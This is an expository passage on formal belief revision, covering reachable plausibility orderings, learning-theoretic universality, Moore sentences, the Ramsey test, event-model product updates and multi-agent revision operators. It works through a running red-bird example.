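Liberatore asks which orderings an agent can reach under a given policy through some sequence of evidence. An agent who starts with all worlds equally plausible can reach any ordering under lexicographic, natural or restrained revision. She first learns a description of the worlds that should end up least plausible, then of those on the next level, and so on up to the top. Learning each description moves the worlds it describes above all the others. To reach w1 > w3 > w2 > w4, for example, she learns descriptions true only at w4, w2, w3 and w1, in that order. She can completely reverse any ordering by the same method.

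But these three policies can only split levels, not merge them, so two worlds that an agent ranks differently can never become equally plausible to her. For example, an agent who thinks a red mammal less plausible than a brown one can come to think the opposite, but no evidence will make her undecided between them. Nor can she become dogmatic in Liberatore's sense, believing one thing and finding all the alternatives equally implausible, unless she already ranked those alternatives equally.

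The forgetful rule, by contrast, can merge levels and make an agent dogmatic. But it cannot produce every ordering from a state in which all worlds are level, because it leaves at most two levels after evidence that contradicts the agent's beliefs. Liberatore observes that the forgetful rule and lexicographic revision together can take an agent from any ordering to any other except the one in which all worlds are level.

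That last exception applies to any policy that satisfies Success and leaves the ordering unchanged when the evidence is a tautology. If all worlds are level after she learns p, then she believes only tautologies, so p must be a tautology, which means the ordering was already level. An agent who wants to forget everything therefore needs contraction or something similar. These results show what each policy makes possible, but not whether the required evidence is likely. The reversal above, for instance, requires a series of false reports.

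### Reaching the truth

Van Benthem and Smets remark that Success lets the latest evidence override long experience to the contrary. This raises the question of whether an agent who keeps revising will end up with true beliefs. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets examined this question by combining belief revision with formal learning theory, which studies when a learner can settle on the right hypothesis.

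They assume that everything the agent observes is true, and that she eventually observes every truth she is able to observe, in any order and perhaps many times. She succeeds if, whichever world is actual, from some time on she believes exactly what is true there. She does not have to know that this time has come. A policy is universal if, from a suitably chosen starting order, it succeeds whenever any method at all would. They prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal and that natural revision is not.

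The animal example shows why natural revision fails. Suppose the agent notices when "bird" or "red" is true but never when either is false. Her starting order has to work for each of the four worlds.

- If w4 is actual, she never observes anything, so w4 must be the only world at the top from the beginning.
- If w2 is actual, she only ever observes "bird", so she must rank w2 above w1.
- If w3 is actual, she only ever observes "red", so she must rank w3 above w1.

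So w4 comes first and w1 last. Suppose that w1 is actual and she observes "red", "bird", "red", "bird" and so on. Under natural revision she moves to w3 when she observes "red", and then to w2 when she observes "bird", because w2 still ranks above w1. The next "red" takes her back to w3. She alternates forever between believing that it is a red non-bird and believing that it is a bird that is not red, and never believes that it is a red bird. Restrained revision produces the same cycle, since there are no ties to break in w1's favor. Under conditioning or lexicographic revision she reaches w1 after two observations and stays there.

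Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets also find that the starting order sometimes cannot have a most plausible world. Suppose a machine has a secret whole number n, and eventually prints n and every larger number, in no particular order. The agent has to find n. Her best guess is the smallest number printed so far, which will be right once n appears. To guess this way, she must start out finding 2 more plausible than 1, 3 more plausible than 2, and so on without end, so no world is most plausible. Once the machine has printed a number, only finitely many candidates are left, and one of them is most plausible. Under the standard models' requirement that every non-empty set of worlds have a most plausible member, neither conditioning nor lexicographic revision is universal.

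The assumption that all observations are true also matters. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets consider agents who make finitely many errors and later receive a correction for each one. Lexicographic revision is still universal under these conditions, but conditioning is not, because a single false observation can permanently delete the actual world.

These results favour lexicographic revision for an agent who repeatedly observes the same facts. They do not determine what she should believe after only two pieces of evidence, one of them weak, as in Alice's situation with Bob.

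## Evidence about the agent's own beliefs

An agent may change her own beliefs by accepting evidence about them, whereas learning that an animal is red does not change its colour. Suppose she believes that the animal is a bird and has no view on its colour. The actual world is w3, so the animal is a red mammal. A companion tells her, "It is red, and you do not believe it is." The companion is right, but if the agent accepts the statement, she comes to believe that the animal is red, and the statement becomes false.

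The philosopher G. E. Moore first noted how absurd it sounds to assert "p, but I do not believe p", and Wittgenstein named the puzzle Moore's paradox. Logicians call "p, and she does not believe p" the Moore sentence. We write m for the companion's version of it:

m = red and not B(red).

### Why she cannot believe it

According to *Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief* (2020), Hintikka's solution to Moore's paradox was that the Moore sentence m is not a contradiction but "she believes m" is.

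1. Suppose she believes m. Then she believes both halves of it, so B(red) and B(not B(red)) are true.
2. By transitivity, B(red) implies B(B(red)).
3. So she believes that she believes the animal is red, and also that she does not.
4. Seriality rules this out, because no accessible world can make both true.

Moore's speaker sounds absurd because we normally presume that speakers believe, or at least could believe, what they say. The companion can sensibly say m to the agent because the companion can believe it.

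Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, shows what each condition contributes. Whatever her accessibility relation, she cannot believe m while it is true, because believing m includes believing that the animal is red. But without transitivity, she can believe m when it is false. Suppose there are only two worlds, each with a single arrow to the other, and the animal is red only at the second. At the first world, she considers only the second possible, and there the animal is red but she believes it is not, since only the first world is accessible from the second. So at the first world she falsely believes m.

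In KD45, if the agent can believe a sentence, she can believe it correctly. Suppose she believes s at w. By seriality, some world v is accessible from w, and s is true at v. She has the same beliefs at v as at w, so at v she believes s correctly. A sentence s is therefore unbelievable exactly when it can never be both true and believed, that is, when it is equivalent to "s, and she does not believe s".

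The AGM postulates cannot all apply to m. Success requires her to believe m after revising by it. Since m is true at w1 and w3, it is consistent, so Consistency requires her revised beliefs to be consistent too. The proof shows that she cannot meet both requirements. Van Benthem and Smets point out that Success looks obvious but becomes the most controversial postulate once the language includes sentences about beliefs, because it can require an agent to accept a falsehood.

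### What happens when she learns it

World deletion shows what she should believe instead. It removes w2 and w4, where m is false.

| World | m before | Accessible before | Accessible after | m after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (red bird) | true | w1, w2 | w1 | false |
| w2 (bird, not red) | false | w1, w2 | no longer in the model | – |
| w3 (red, not a bird) | true | w1, w2 | w1 | false |
| w4 (neither) | false | w1, w2 | no longer in the model | – |

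She now correctly believes that the animal is red and that m is false. The companion's statement was useful evidence, although she does not believe it afterwards.

Suppose the companion then says it again. Under arrow deletion, her only remaining arrows lead to w1, where m is now false, so the repetition deletes them all and she believes everything. In *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, Yamada (2026) proves that if a sentence, whenever it starts out true, becomes false after enough repetitions, then some fixed number of repetitions leaves the agent with no accessible worlds, whatever model she starts in. An agent who treats the statement as soft information avoids this, because radical upgrade changes nothing when the evidence is false everywhere.

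A sentence about her beliefs can also become true when she accepts it. Suppose the animal is a brown mammal and the companion says, falsely, "It is red, or you believe it is." Arrow deletion leaves her only the arrow to w1. She now believes that the animal is red, which makes the sentence true. Yamada calls it the self-fulfilling sentence.

### Which sentences become false when learned

In *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, Holliday and Icard (2010) work out which sentences behave like m. They call a sentence successful if it always stays true when the agent learns it by world deletion, and self-refuting if it always becomes false. They consider only cases where the sentence is true at the actual world and at some accessible world. Sentences stating plain facts are successful, and m is self-refuting.

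Their answer uses a standard form. If the agent's relation satisfies KD45, we can rewrite any sentence about the facts and her beliefs as one or more alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative combines up to three ingredients:

- plain facts, such as "it is red";
- plain sentences that she believes;
- plain sentences that she considers possible, meaning that they are true at some accessible world.

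In this form, m consists of the fact "red" and the possibility "not red".

Suppose she learns a sentence with only one alternative. Her beliefs are the same at all her accessible worlds, so she keeps exactly those accessible worlds where the plain facts are true. The facts do not change, and she keeps her beliefs in plain sentences because refinement never removes them. Only a possibility can disappear, which happens if no accessible world combines it with the plain facts. No world combines "red" with "not red", so m always becomes false.

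Other sentences become false only for some agents. One example is "it is a bird, and you consider it possible that it is red". If all four worlds are accessible to the agent, w1 and w2 remain after she learns this, and the sentence is still true. But suppose she believes there are no red birds, so that only w2, w3 and w4 are accessible, and w2 is the actual world. The sentence is true because w3 is accessible. When she learns it, she loses w3, where the animal is not a bird, and no longer considers "red" possible. Holliday and Icard call this wider class Moorean and prove that a sentence with one alternative is unsuccessful exactly when it is Moorean.

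They prove that if a sentence with several alternatives is unsuccessful, at least one of the alternatives must be Moorean, though it may be hard to spot. One of their examples, adapted to the animal, is "it is neither a bird nor red, or it is a bird and you either believe that it is a bird or consider it possible that it is red". Suppose the agent who believes there are no red birds learns this at w2. She loses w3 and keeps w2 and w4. She still doesn't believe that the animal is a bird, and she no longer considers "red" possible, so the sentence is now false.

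A disjunction of two Moore sentences can also be harmless. An example is "it is red and you do not believe it is, or it is not red and you do not believe it isn't". For an agent with no view on the colour, this is true at every world, so she deletes no worlds and it stays true. Holliday and Icard's exact conditions, given in an appendix, therefore depend on whether another disjunct compensates for the one that becomes false.

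These results depend on introspection. In the earlier relation without the arrow from w2 to w1, "you have no view on its colour" is true at w1 and false at w2. If the agent learns this sentence at w1, she deletes w2 and comes to believe that the animal is red. The sentence therefore becomes false, even though it contains no plain fact. An introspective agent would already have known that she had no view, so she would have learned nothing.

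Holliday and Icard also connect the Moore sentence to the logician Frederic Fitch's paradox about knowledge. If there is a truth p that someone does not know, there is also a truth she cannot know, namely "p, and she does not know p".

### Before the evidence and after it

We can ask two questions about an agent who learns p:

- What does she believe, conditional on p, about how things were before she learned it?
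- Once she has learned p, what does she believe about how things are now?

The formula for the first is the conditional belief B(q | p), and the formula for the second is [!p] B(q). Both depend on the most plausible p-worlds, but for the second we evaluate q there after she has learned p. The general law is therefore

[!p] B(q) ↔ (p → B([!p] q | p)).

If q is a plain fact, this reduces to the earlier law, and the two questions have the same answer. Van Benthem draws the same distinction for knowledge, between knowing something after the information arrives and knowing a conditional beforehand, and notes that the difference is negligible for plain facts.

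The answers differ when the evidence is m. The most plausible world where m is true is w1.

| Sentence | Conditional on m | After learning m |
|---|---|---|
| it is red | she believes it | she believes it |
| I believe that it is red | she believes it is false | she believes it |
| m | she believes it | she believes it is false |

Everyday cases work the same way. Conditional on her friends having organised a surprise party for her, an agent believes that she has no idea about it. After someone tells her about the party, she believes that she knows about it.

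Camargo reads the AGM theory as an answer to the first question. On this reading, K\*p uses the evidence to describe how things were before the evidence arrived, so it contains p but not "someone told me that p". Success then holds for m, because B(m | m) is trivially true. But K\*m contains both "it is red" and "I do not believe that it is red". This accurately describes the agent's earlier situation, but it cannot be an introspective agent's current set of beliefs.

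### A clash with plain evidence

Introspection also conflicts with the postulates when the evidence is a plain fact. Suppose that an agent has no view on p, and that her belief set K and the revised set K\*p are both introspective. An introspective set contains B(q) whenever it contains q, and "not B(q)" whenever it lacks q.

1. K does not contain p, so by introspection it contains "not B(p)".
2. K does not contain "not p", so by Vacuity she keeps all her beliefs. K\*p therefore contains "not B(p)".
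3. By Success, K\*p contains p.
4. By introspection, K\*p contains B(p).
5. K\*p is inconsistent, although p is consistent, so Consistency fails.

The proof requires very little introspection. Step 1 uses only her belief that she has no view on p, and step 4 uses only her awareness of what she has just learned. To avoid the clash by weakening the logic, we would have to deny that people ever notice both that they have no view on a question and what they have just learned.

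The problem comes from expansion. If she has no view on the colour, K contains "I do not believe that it is red". The evidence "red" is compatible with K, since everything in K is true at w1 and the animal is red there. Vacuity therefore requires her to believe everything in K + red, including the Moore sentence m. Her old belief that she does not believe it is red becomes false only once she believes the evidence.

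The founders of the theory did not face this problem because their belief sets contain no sentences about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that AGM cannot express "she believes that she does not believe p", whereas Segerberg's dynamic doxastic logic can. Camargo restates Inclusion and Vacuity for a language that includes such sentences. We now ask whether q is true, after the revision, at every previously accessible world where p is true, instead of whether q follows from K and p. The animal is red at only one accessible world, w1, and after the revision she believes at w1 that it is red. So the restated Vacuity requires her to believe that she believes it, which is correct. Camargo still allows only plain facts as evidence, because otherwise no revision rule would satisfy Success.

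Another solution is to put a time into every sentence, as Friedman and Halpern do for changes in the world. At noon she believes "at noon I do not believe that it is red". If she learns at one o'clock that it is red, she can keep this belief and add "at one o'clock I believe that it is red". Vacuity then holds without contradiction. She can also accept the companion's statement if it includes a time, as in "it is red, and at noon you did not believe it was".

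### The Ramsey test

Conditional sentences cause a similar problem. In 1929 Frank Ramsey suggested that people who argue about "if p, will q?" are adding p hypothetically to what they know and arguing about q on that basis. Gärdenfors turned this into a principle about belief revision, the Ramsey test. If p > q is the conditional "if p, then q", then

K contains p > q if and only if K\*p contains q.

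Bonanno's translation of the postulates into belief and conditionals relied on the same link. The difficulty starts when K contains conditionals, so that the postulates apply to them too.

The test makes revision monotonic, which means that an agent with more beliefs also has more beliefs after the same evidence. Suppose that K' contains everything in K, and that q is in K\*p. By the Ramsey test, p > q is in K, so it is in K'. By the test again, q is in K'\*p. In symbols,

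if K is a subset of K', then K\*p is a subset of K'\*p.

Gärdenfors proved that the Ramsey test is incompatible with a plausible set of revision postulates. We can see the conflict in the animal example. Start with an agent who has no views about the animal, and expand her belief set in three ways:

- K1 adds "it is a bird";
- K2 adds "it is red";
- K3 adds both.

Expansion removes nothing, so K3 contains everything in K1 and everything in K2. Let the evidence e be "it is a bird or it is red, but not both", which is true at w2 and w3.

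1. K1 is compatible with e, so by Vacuity K1\*e contains "it is a bird".
2. K2 is compatible with e, so by Vacuity K2\*e contains "it is red". By Success it also contains e, so it contains "it is not a bird".
3. By monotonicity, K3\*e contains everything in K1\*e and K2\*e, so it contains both "it is a bird" and "it is not a bird".
4. But e is consistent, so this violates Consistency.

Someone who believes that an animal is a red bird, and then learns that it has only one of the two properties, must give up "bird", give up "red", or suspend judgment about which to keep. All three responses violate monotonicity, because an agent who started with only one of these beliefs could have kept it.

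The argument has four premises that people might reject.

| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| The Ramsey test is the right criterion for conditionals | Rott, in 1986 |
| The conditionals that pass the test belong to the belief set | Levi |
| Adding a compatible plain fact removes no conditionals | dynamic logics of belief change |
| Vacuity, Success and Consistency hold for plain evidence | those who weaken the postulates |

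Without the Ramsey test, revision need not be monotonic. Levi accepts the test but denies that the conditionals are members of the belief set. K3 can then contain all the plain sentences in K1 without containing the conditionals that an agent with K1 accepts, so the proof of monotonicity fails. But Success requires an agent who revises by a conditional to include it in her belief set, so on Levi's proposal she cannot take conditionals as evidence in the ordinary way.

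I think the best response is to reject the third premise, because this explains what goes wrong. An agent who believes only that the animal is a bird has w1 and w2 accessible, and ranks w2 above w3. She therefore accepts "if it has exactly one of the two properties, it is a bird". An agent who believes only that it is red ranks w3 above w2 and accepts the opposite conditional. Once either of them believes that it is a red bird, w2 and w3 are both below the top, and no ordering can put each above the other. At least one agent must therefore lose her conditional belief when she learns the animal's other property, although this property was compatible with everything she believed about the animal. Her conditional beliefs describe how she would react to evidence, and new evidence can change how she would react, just as it can end her ignorance.

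The *Encyclopedia* gives an example of contraction, which is supposed only to remove beliefs. Suppose someone believes that the man in the next hotel room is totally deaf. If she gives up this belief, she gains support for "if I practise the trumpet in the middle of the night, I will keep him awake", so her new belief set is not a subset of the old one.

Dynamic logics make conditional belief and learning part of the language and give separate laws for how each changes. As van Benthem and Smets point out, conditional belief B(q | p) in these logics keeps much of the idea behind the Ramsey test, and an agent need not keep all her conditional beliefs from one state to the next. It is less clear how the AGM theory itself should handle conditional and modal sentences. According to the *Encyclopedia*, nobody has yet constructed an AGM-style operation that is generally recognised as adequate for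 them.

Others weaken the postulates. Bonanno thinks Vacuity is wrong for learning, so he can block the first two steps. If an agent who believes only that the animal is a bird may add w3 when she learns e, K1\*e need not contain "it is a bird". But this gives up Vacuity for plain facts, and the conflict with conditionals gives no independent reason to doubt it there.

### Restating the postulates

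When the evidence and the resulting beliefs concern only plain facts, it makes no difference whether we evaluate them before or after the agent learns. In that case, introspection and Moore sentences don't count against the eight postulates. For sentences about her own beliefs, five of the postulates need to specify the time of evaluation.

| Postulate | Version for sentences about her beliefs |
|---|---|
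| Success | she believes that p was true just before she learned it |
| Inclusion and Vacuity | if p is compatible with her beliefs, she believes exactly what is true, after she learns p, at all the accessible worlds where p was true |
| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | if q is still possible for her after she learns p, refining by q has the same result as learning at once that p is true and that q is true after p |

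The last row uses van Benthem's rule for combining two announcements. For plain facts, all three rows reduce to the original postulates. Closure needs no change, and Consistency still applies to any evidence compatible with what she knows. Extensionality holds as long as equivalent sentences are true at the same worlds of every model.

Even the restated Success has a limit, because it concerns what was true before she learned the evidence. Suppose that at one o'clock the companion says, "It is red, and at one o'clock you do not believe it is." If she accepts this immediately, she believes at one o'clock that it is red, so the sentence is false. Dating the sentence does not help, because the date is the moment when she is deciding what to believe.

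## Revising one agent's relation in a model of several agents

When an agent accepts evidence about her own beliefs, she may change the beliefs that the evidence describes. With several agents, her beliefs can also change without anyone else noticing. A model of several agents gives each one an accessibility relation over the same set of worlds, so changing one agent's relation may change what the others believe about her.

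Suppose Ann and Bob are looking at the strange animal from a distance. Each believes that it is a bird, has no view on its colour, and believes that the other is in the same position. So from every world, both have arrows to w1 (red bird) and w2 (bird, not red). The actual world is w3, where the animal is a red mammal. Ann then sees through binoculars that it is red, and Bob does not notice her looking. She should now believe that it is a red bird. Bob's beliefs should not change, so he should still believe that Ann has no view on the colour.

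No rearrangement of Ann's arrows among the four worlds gives this result. If we delete all her arrows to w2, she believes at both w1 and w2 that the animal is red. Bob considers exactly those worlds possible, so he now believes that she believes it is red. If we delete only her arrow from w3 to w2, Bob's beliefs are as required but Ann's are not. At w3 she considers only w1 possible, and at w1 she still has no view on the colour. So she believes both that the animal is red and that she has no view on its colour.

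Ann has seen the colour at the red-bird world she considers possible but not at the one Bob considers possible, so we need two copies of w1.

### Events that some agents do not notice

Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki developed a systematic way to make these copies in 1998, using event models. An event model has three parts:

- a set of events that might be happening;
- a precondition for each event, which is a sentence that must be true for the event to happen;
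- arrows between events for each agent. An arrow from e to f means that when e happens, the agent considers it possible that f is happening.

We combine the event model with the original model by taking their product. Its worlds are the pairs (w, e) for which the precondition of e is true at w. The facts at (w, e) are the facts at w. An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if and only if

she had an arrow from w to v, and she has an arrow from e to f.

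Ann's case needs two events. In *look*, she sees that the animal is red, so the precondition is "it is red". In *nothing*, nothing relevant happens, and the precondition is a tautology. If the actual event is *look*, Ann considers only *look* possible and Bob only *nothing*. If the actual event is *nothing*, both consider only *nothing* possible. The product has six worlds, and the actual one is (w3, look).

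| World | Accessible to Ann | Accessible to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| (w1, look), (w3, look) | (w1, look) | (w1, nothing), (w2, nothing) |
| (w1, nothing), (w2, nothing), (w3, nothing), (w4, nothing) | (w1, nothing), (w2, nothing) | (w1, nothing), (w2, nothing) |

At the actual world, Ann believes that the animal is a red bird, and believes that she believes it. Bob still has no view on the colour and believes that Ann has none either. Ann also believes that Bob thinks she has no view, because Bob's arrows at (w1, look) lead to worlds where she has none.

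World deletion is a special case of product update. If the event model contains one event with precondition p, and every agent has an arrow from that event to itself, the product contains only the p-worlds and the arrows between them.

### When the news contradicts a belief

Now suppose the expert privately tells Ann that the animal is not a bird. We replace *look* with an event *tell*, whose precondition is "it is not a bird". Ann's arrows from w3 led to w1 and w2, where the animal is a bird, so neither (w1, tell) nor (w2, tell) exists. At the actual world, (w3, tell), she has no accessible worlds, so she believes everything. Bob's beliefs do not change.

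The cause is the same as for a single agent. Every arrow in the product corresponds to an arrow in the original model, so the product is a refinement of that model.

The collapse is harder to avoid with several agents, because a private event leaves those who miss it with false beliefs. After Ann looks through the binoculars, Bob is wrong about what she believes. If she then tells him truthfully that she believes the animal is red, he loses all his arrows. Smets gives a similar example in *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics*. Charles secretly looks at a coin, sees heads, and privately tells Alice that he knows this. Alice had no view on the coin, so she could accept that it is heads by ordinary refinement. But she believed that Charles did not know, so the product leaves her with no accessible worlds.

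### Ranking the events

Baltag and Smets's theory avoids the collapse by giving each agent a plausibility ordering of the events as well as the worlds. The product then needs a rule for combining the two, which they call the Action-Priority Rule. For a given agent, (v, f) is at least as plausible as (w, e) if and only if either

- f is strictly more plausible than e, and her knowledge does not distinguish w from v; or
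- e and f are equally plausible, and v is at least as plausible as w.

The ordering of events takes priority, and the ordering of worlds decides between world-event pairs whose events are equally plausible. If the agent can tell two events apart, pairs that contain them belong to different cells, and she does not compare those pairs.

Suppose Ann and Bob know nothing for certain about the animal, and both rank w1 and w2 first, then w4, then w3. The expert privately tells Ann that it is not a bird. Ann can distinguish the event *tell* from the event *nothing*. Bob cannot, and he considers *nothing* the more plausible of the two. At (w3, *tell*), their rankings are as follows.

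| Agent | Worlds, most plausible first |
|---|---|
| Ann | (w4, tell), then (w3, tell) |
| Bob | (w1, nothing) and (w2, nothing), then (w4, nothing), (w3, nothing), (w4, tell), (w3, tell) |

Ann now believes that the animal is neither a bird nor red, as she would if she were the only agent. Bob's beliefs have not changed, but his ranking still includes, at the bottom, the worlds where the expert spoke to Ann. If Ann later convinces him that she believes the animal is not a bird, he can move to (w4, tell) and keep his beliefs consistent.

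Smets defends the priority of events by arguing that the ordering of events captures what the agent believes is happening now, while the ordering of worlds captures her past beliefs, and that new beliefs should revise old ones. The rule also covers soft information. If Ann does not fully trust the expert, we can give her two events she cannot tell apart, one in which the expert is right and one in which the expert is wrong. If Ann ranks the first higher, the result is radical upgrade.

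The choice of events matters even when nobody notices them. Suppose the event model for Ann's look contains only *look* and *nothing*. If Bob later learns that she looked, but not what she saw, he will conclude that the animal is red, because *look* can only happen when it is red. Smets points out the same problem for Charles and the coin, and solves it by adding an event in which Charles sees tails. Here we add an event in which Ann sees that the animal is not red, and Bob finds it as plausible as *look*. On learning that she looked, he then believes that she has a view on the colour, but still has none himself.

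Copies are unnecessary if the change is public. Suppose Bob hears the expert speak to Ann, and it is obvious to both that Ann trusts the expert and Bob does not. We can reorder Ann's worlds and leave Bob's unchanged. Bob then believes that the animal is a bird and that Ann mistakenly believes it is not.

### Revising a model that has no ordering

Planning programs for robots and other agents often must track what each agent believes about the others. These programs usually store a single possible-worlds model with no plausibility ordering and change it after every action. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask what the AGM postulates require in this setting.

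Thielscher and Son consider only evidence of the form "Ann comes to believe p", where p is a plain fact. The belief set K contains every sentence that is true at the actual world, including sentences about what each agent believes. Every sentence or its negation is true there, so no such set can be a proper subset of another. Thielscher and Son therefore compare only beliefs about plain facts. They treat K as a subset of K' if every agent who believes a plain fact according to K also believes it according to K'.

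To expand K by "Ann believes p", they build a new model from three parts:

- the old model, unchanged;
- a replica of it, without Ann's arrows to worlds where p is false;
- a new actual world, with the same facts as the old one. Ann's arrows from it lead to the replicas of her old accessible p-worlds. Everyone else's lead into the old model.

When Ann learns that the animal is red, the new model has nine worlds. Her only arrow from the new actual world leads to the replica of w1, so she believes that the animal is a red bird. Bob's arrows lead to the old w1 and w2, so all his beliefs stay the same. But his arrows within the replica stay in the replica, where Ann has already seen the colour, so she believes that Bob believes that she believes the animal is red, although she looked in secret. The product with *look* and *nothing* did not have this fault.

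The generalised postulates look much like the originals:

- Success requires Ann to believe p.
- Inclusion and Vacuity require that if she did not believe "not p", every agent ends up with the same beliefs about plain facts as after expansion.
- Consistency now has two parts. If p is consistent, Ann's new beliefs must be consistent, and nobody else's beliefs may become inconsistent.
- Superexpansion and Subexpansion compare learning "p and q" with learning p and then expanding by q, again only for plain facts.

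No postulate restricts what the agents believe about each other's beliefs. Thielscher and Son say that such requirements seem harder to justify.

Their simplest operator generalises full meet. If p is compatible with Ann's beliefs, the operator expands the model. Otherwise it replaces the model with one in which nobody has any view about the facts, and expands that. Thielscher and Son prove that this operator satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates. Yet when the expert privately tells Ann that the animal is not a bird, Bob stops believing that it is one, although he heard nothing. He also comes to believe that Ann has no view about anything. The postulates permit this because Vacuity applies only when the news is compatible with Ann's beliefs, and Inclusion prevents Bob from gaining beliefs about the facts but not from losing them. A further postulate requiring agents who receive no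 evidence to keep their beliefs about the facts would exclude this operator.

Full meet also violates the second Darwiche-Pearl postulate, C2, which requires that when new evidence contradicts earlier evidence, the agent ends up with the beliefs she would have had from the new evidence alone. Suppose Ann learns that the animal is red, and then that it is not. The second report contradicts her new belief, so the operator discards the model, and both she and Bob lose the belief that the animal is a bird. If she had learned only that it was not red, both would have kept that belief. Full meet violates Independence in a similar way. If Ann sees that the animal is red and the expert then tells Bob that it is not a bird, Ann forgets the colour.

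Full meet revision cannot satisfy C2, because it makes Ann's new beliefs about the facts depend only on her old ones and the evidence, and no such rule can satisfy both C2 and the AGM postulates.

### Changing each accessible world

Thielscher and Son then define two operators, *ev* and *rb*, using event models whose events can change the facts at the worlds Ann considers possible. Let p be a basic sentence, a negated one, or several of these joined by "and". We write u⋆p for the world that results from making p true at u and leaving all other basic facts as they are. (Thielscher and Son also allow rules that link basic sentences, but we can do without them here.)

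- Under *ev*, if Ann does not believe "not p", she keeps her accessible p-worlds. If she does believe it, she replaces each accessible world u with u⋆p.
- Under *rb*, she always replaces each accessible world u with u⋆p.

Neither operator changes other agents' beliefs about the facts, so Bob forgets nothing, but both disturb Ann's beliefs about beliefs. After either change, her arrows from the worlds she now considers possible lead back to an unchanged copy of the old model. So when she learns that the animal is red, she believes that it is red and that she has no view on its colour. Under *ev*, Bob has no arrows from the worlds she now considers possible, so she also believes that he believes everything. Changing a few arrows in the event models would repair both faults, but the postulates do not require this because they concern only beliefs about plain facts.

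Thielscher and Son state that *ev* satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates, and that *rb* satisfies both these and the postulates for repeated revision. Two small examples show that both claims are false.

*rb* violates Vacuity. Suppose Ann believes only that the animal is a bird if and only if it is red, so her accessible worlds are w1 (a red bird) and w4 (neither red nor a bird). She then learns that it is red. This is compatible with her beliefs, so Vacuity requires her to keep only w1 and conclude that it is a bird. But *rb* keeps w1 and replaces w4 with w3, where the animal is red but not a bird, so she has no view on whether it is a bird.

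For *ev*, we need a third basic sentence, "it can fly". Suppose Ann considers two worlds possible, and the animal is not red in either. In one, it is a bird that can fly. In the other, it is not a bird and cannot fly. The table compares learning "it is a red bird" with learning "it is red" and then expanding by "it is a bird".

| Accessible world at the start | After "red bird" | After "red" | After expanding by "bird" |
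|---|---|---|---|
| bird, can fly, not red | red bird, can fly | red bird, can fly | red bird, can fly |
| not a bird, cannot fly, not red | red bird, cannot fly | red, not a bird, cannot fly | removed |

After learning "it is red", Ann still considers it possible that the animal is a bird. Subexpansion therefore requires that on learning "it is a red bird", she believe everything she would believe after learning "it is red" and then "it is a bird", including that the animal can fly. Under *ev*, she has no view on whether it can fly. She believed that if the animal was a bird, it could fly, and she loses this belief although the news contradicted only her belief about the colour.

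*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) gives the full proofs, which consider one accessible world at a time. They rely on the fact that if q is true at u⋆p, then u⋆p is the same world as u⋆(p and q). This does not cover the accessible worlds where q is false at u⋆p. Expansion by q removes these worlds, whereas revision by "p and q" keeps them but changes them so that q is true. If Ann has only one accessible world, none is left out, and the counterexamples disappear.

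Changing each accessible world separately is a world-change update. So *rb* treats the observation that an animal is red like the news that someone has just painted it red. Given that news, Ann would be right to have no view on whether it is a bird. By contrast, *ev* revises correctly when the evidence is compatible with Ann's beliefs, but performs a world-change update when it is not.

Also, when C2 and Vacuity conflict, one of the two operators satisfies C2 and the other satisfies Vacuity. Suppose again that w1 and w4 are accessible to Ann, and that she learns first that the animal is a bird and then that it is not.

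| Operator | After "bird" | After "not a bird" | If she learns only "not a bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ev* | w1 | w3 | w4 |
| *rb* | w1, w2 | w3, w4 | w3, w4 |

Under *ev*, which satisfies Vacuity, Ann comes to believe that the animal is red, but without the first report she would have believed that it is not red. Thielscher and Son note that *ev* satisfies C2 only under extra conditions. Under *rb*, the first report makes no difference, as C2 requires, but the operator violates Vacuity at the first step. Satisfying both would require the model to store something beyond Ann's accessible worlds, such as an ordering.

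### Distances between models

Another way to keep Bob's beliefs in place is to require that the whole model change as little as possible. Guillaume Aucher studied this kind of revision for private announcements in 2010. In *On Distances Between KD45n Kripke Models and Their Use for Belief Revision*, Caridroit, Konieczny and colleagues model an outside observer with beliefs about the facts and about what each agent believes. The observer's epistemic state is a finite set of models, and the evidence can be any sentence about the facts and the agents' beliefs. After learning p, the observer moves to the models that make p true and are closest to one of the old ones. This applies Dalal's idea for worlds to whole models.

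A distance between models should be zero exactly when they are bisimilar, because bisimilar models differ at most in redundant worlds. If the distance between them were positive, it would depend on how we represent the agents' beliefs as well as on the beliefs themselves. Caridroit and colleagues therefore reduce each model to its smallest bisimilar version before comparing it with another.

Their simplest distance measures how deeply two models agree. Any two models agree to depth 0. They agree to depth 1 if the same basic sentences are true at their actual worlds. They agree to depth 2 if, in addition, each agent's arrows from the actual world of either model match arrows in the other to worlds with the same facts, and so on for longer paths of arrows. If neither model has more than m worlds, the distance between them is

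m + 1 − the greatest depth, up to m + 1, to which they agree.

A first model has one world, with an arrow from it to itself for each agent. The animal is a red bird, both agents believe this, each believes that the other does, and so on. A second model has three worlds, x, y and z, of which x is the actual world. The animal is a red bird at x and z, and a bird that is not red at y.

| World | Accessible to Ann | Accessible to Bob |
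|---|---|---|
| x (red bird) | x | z |
| z (red bird) | y | z |
| y (bird, not red) | y | y |

Both agents again believe that the animal is a red bird, but Bob wrongly believes that Ann believes it is not red. The models agree to depth 1, because the animal is a red bird at both actual worlds. They agree to depth 2, because Ann's and Bob's arrows from x both lead to a red bird. They do not agree to depth 3, because Bob's arrow followed by Ann's leads to a bird that is not red, whereas every path in the first model leads to a red bird. With m = 3, the distance is 4 − 2 = 2. If Bob had been wrong about the animal's colour, the models would have agreed only to depth 1, and the distance would have been 3.

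Caridroit and colleagues want a distance to satisfy two main conditions besides the usual properties. A difference closer to the actual world should count for more. For instance, in a card game it is worse to be wrong about what an opponent believes than about what the opponent believes you believe about them. The number of facts that differ at a world should also matter, not only whether any do. They compare five distances.

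| Distance based on | Nearer differences count for more | Number of differing facts counts |
|---|---|---|
| depth of agreement | yes | no |
| the largest difference between matched worlds | no | yes |
| the largest difference up to each depth, added up | yes | yes |
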